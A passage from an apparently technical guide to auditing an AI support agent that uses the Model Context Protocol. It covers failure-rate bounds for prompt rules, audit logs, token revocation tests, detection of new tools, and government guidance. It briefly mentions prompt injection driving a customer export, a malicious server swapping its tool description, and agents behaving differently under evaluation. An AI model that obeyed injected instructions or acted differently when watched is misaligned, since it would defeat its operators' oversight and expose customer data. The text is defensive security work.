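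Someone still has to read the code, because these tests wouldn't reveal a separate branch that exempts one employee number. A single test run can also miss timing faults. The system might handle two simultaneous refunds correctly by chance, so the tester should repeat that test many times.

A tester can't list every condition to check for a prompt instruction, because the model's action depends on the whole conversation and people can word a request in endless ways. Even identical prompts may lead to different actions, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre and its partners in four other countries. Testers can only try a sample of conversations and estimate how often the model breaks the instruction.

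Suppose a tester runs 200 independent trials, the number of tasks in *Prompts Don't Protect*, and the model never breaks the rule. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^200. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

```text
(1 − p)^200 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149
```

A failure rate of about 1.5% is compatible with 200 clean trials. At that rate, an agent that received 1,000 such requests a day would break the rule about 15 times a day. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

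Bob can also keep trying. At a failure rate of 1.49%, 200 independent attempts would give him a 95% chance of getting at least one refund.

Even this bound is optimistic, because it applies only to requests like those in the sample, and Bob chooses his own wording. ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

Running the real agent as well as the script is still worthwhile because doing so can show how often the model attempts forbidden calls and whether it can finish ordinary work within its limits.

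### What a log entry needs

If a customer disputes the kettle refund in December, an investigator has to find out who asked for it, which agent made the call, which rule allowed it and what happened. The customer-records server could write an entry like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:40:12Z",
  "trace": "9c41e07b52d84f6a",
  "user": "alice-4417",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "token_id": "a81f03",
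  "tool": "create_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "1182", "amount": 120 },
  "rule": "refund-rule, version 14",
  "facts": { "already_refunded": 0, "user_limit": 500, "agent_limit": 200 },
  "decision": "allow",
  "result": "paid, payment 90312"
}
```

The log entry must take the identities of the user and the agent from the verified token. It includes an identifier for the token but not the token itself, since anyone who read the log could then use the token. It also records the rule's version and the facts behind the decision, because both change. If Alice's limit falls to 100 dollars in November, the investigator needs the October limit to judge whether the server's October decision was correct.

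The trace identifier links this entry to the gateway's entry for the same call. According to MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, the July revision documents fixed names for passing such identifiers using Trace Context, a web standard. The client can put anything in that field, so the identifier helps match entries but isn't proof of who made the call.

The US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a stored copy of the result is unaltered, and the log doesn't have to hold more customer data. But the sheet doesn't recommend logging the rule the server applied or the facts it relied on, and without them the log shows what happened but not why the server allowed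 the call.

The MCP tools specification recommends that clients log tool use for audit, but doesn't require servers to do so. One client's log would omit calls made through other clients, so the server needs its own log.

To test the log, the reviewer can pick some recent refunds in the payment service and look for the matching log entries. A refund without an entry means either that logging failed or that someone bypassed the server. The refused test calls should all have entries too. ASD's ACSC adds that agents should run where they have no write access to logs. The reviewer can test this by trying to change an entry with the agent's credentials.

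### Testing revocation

The reviewer can measure how long access lasts after an administrator withdraws it. A script signs in as Alice and calls `get_order` every ten seconds. While it runs, an administrator removes her from the support group, and the script records the last call that succeeds. With one-hour tokens, the reviewer should expect a delay of up to an hour. A longer delay suggests that a program is renewing her access or reusing an old authorisation decision.

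The expected delay depends on which control the administrator changes:

| Change | What should stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Alice at the identity provider | New tokens | At once |
| | Calls with her existing token | When it expires |
| Revoke her access token | Calls with that token | Almost at once if the server looks up each token; otherwise when it expires |
| Set her refund limit to zero | Her refunds | The next call |
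| Remove the support agent from the server's list | All its calls | The next call |

In an emergency, the company should therefore change the server's rule as well as the identity provider's settings. The last two rows assume that the server reads current data on every call, but the test may show that it doesn't.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, 2013) defines a standard request for cancelling a token before it expires. The July MCP specification doesn't list this standard among those it builds on, so the reviewer has to check whether the company's authorisation server supports it. Lodderstedt notes that a cancellation may reach some servers later than others, so the script should call every copy of the customer-records server. The reviewer should also revoke Alice's refresh token and check whether her access token stops working, which depends on what the authorisation server supports.

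An identity provider can also notify other systems when someone's access changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for this, covering "human or robotic users". If the company relies on these messages, the reviewer should repeat the test with them switched off. The server should still reject the token once it expires.

### New tools and unused permissions

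All these test results go out of date. As Metere points out, a typical host that admits a server also admits every tool the server adds later.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server that supports change notices should send one when its tool list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. The company can't rely on receiving one. It can instead fetch the list every day and compare the names, descriptions and argument schemas with the versions it approved. The program that does this has to:

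- use a credential that can see every tool;
- read every page of the list, since the server may split it;
- sort the tools before computing a hash, because the specification only recommends a stable order.

A malicious server could still send the checking program a clean list. The NSA describes a demonstration involving WhatsApp in which a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after its second use. A gateway that compares every list it forwards would be more likely to catch this, because it checks what the agents receive.

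The reviewer can test how the company handles a new tool by adding a harmless thirteenth one to the test server. All three callers should get a refusal, whether they call the tool through the gateway or directly, until someone writes a rule for it. The gateway's check should also raise an alert.

Permissions can become excessive without any change to the tools. *MCP-38* describes servers that request more scopes for new features and keep them after those features are retired. Each quarter, the company could compare the permissions it has granted with the calls in its log. If the agent hasn't used a scope for 90 days, someone should justify keeping it or remove it. Some jobs run only once a year, so automatic removal might break them.

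A permission can be used without being needed. If a prompt injection made the agent call `export_customers`, the log would show that permission as active. The log may also show that a limit is too high. If the agent's largest refund all quarter was $140, the company could ask whether the agent needs a $200 limit.

### What the government guidance asks for

On 30 April, the NSA (2026) announced the joint guidance, which covers AI agents in general, and in May it published its own sheet on MCP. Both recommend most of the controls tested here but leave the details to the company.

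| Subject | NSA sheet on MCP | Joint guidance | What neither specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Deny servers any files and networks they don't need | Give agents the minimum their task requires | How to work out what a task needs |
| Individual calls | Check inputs against schemas, expected ranges and context | Check identity and authorisation centrally for every request | How to combine a user's limit with an agent's |
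| Logs | Record parameters, identities and hashes of results | Record tool use, results and changes in privilege, in readable form | Which rule and facts to record |
| Revocation | Warns that MCP doesn't mandate a token lifecycle | Use short-lived credentials and remove elevated rights once a task ends | An acceptable delay, or how to measure it |
| New tools and servers | Keep an inventory and scan the network for unauthorised servers | Keep an approved list of tools and versions, and reconcile the registry of agents with those running | How often to check |
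| Testing | Audit code and use MCP scanners | Use red teams, penetration tests and continuous evaluation | Test cases or a pass mark |

A company could therefore follow both documents and still allow Bob's refund. Its central policy engine could check authorisation for every request, as the guidance recommends, and still wrongly approve the refund because it checked only the agent's limit.

Some of the NSA's criticisms predate MCP's July revision. Citing the November 2025 specification, the NSA criticises MCP for not defining how to associate a session with an identity. MCP has since dropped sessions, though servers still have to identify their callers. The NSA's advice on scanning for unauthorised servers remains useful, particularly for finding servers run by employees that aren't on the company's approved list.

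The joint guidance is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to require human approval before high-impact actions, but it doesn't set a threshold for low risk or high impact. A support agent that reads customer records and pays refunds may fall outside that advice even if it passes all 72 tests. The company therefore has to decide whether a 200-dollar limit makes the task low-risk, and record its reasons.

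ASD's ACSC also says that current methods of evaluating agents can miss critical problems, making reliable validation "nearly impossible". This is a fair warning about predicting what a model will do, but it applies much less to the customer-records server. A tester can read the server's rules, and a script can check its responses to a list of known calls after every change.
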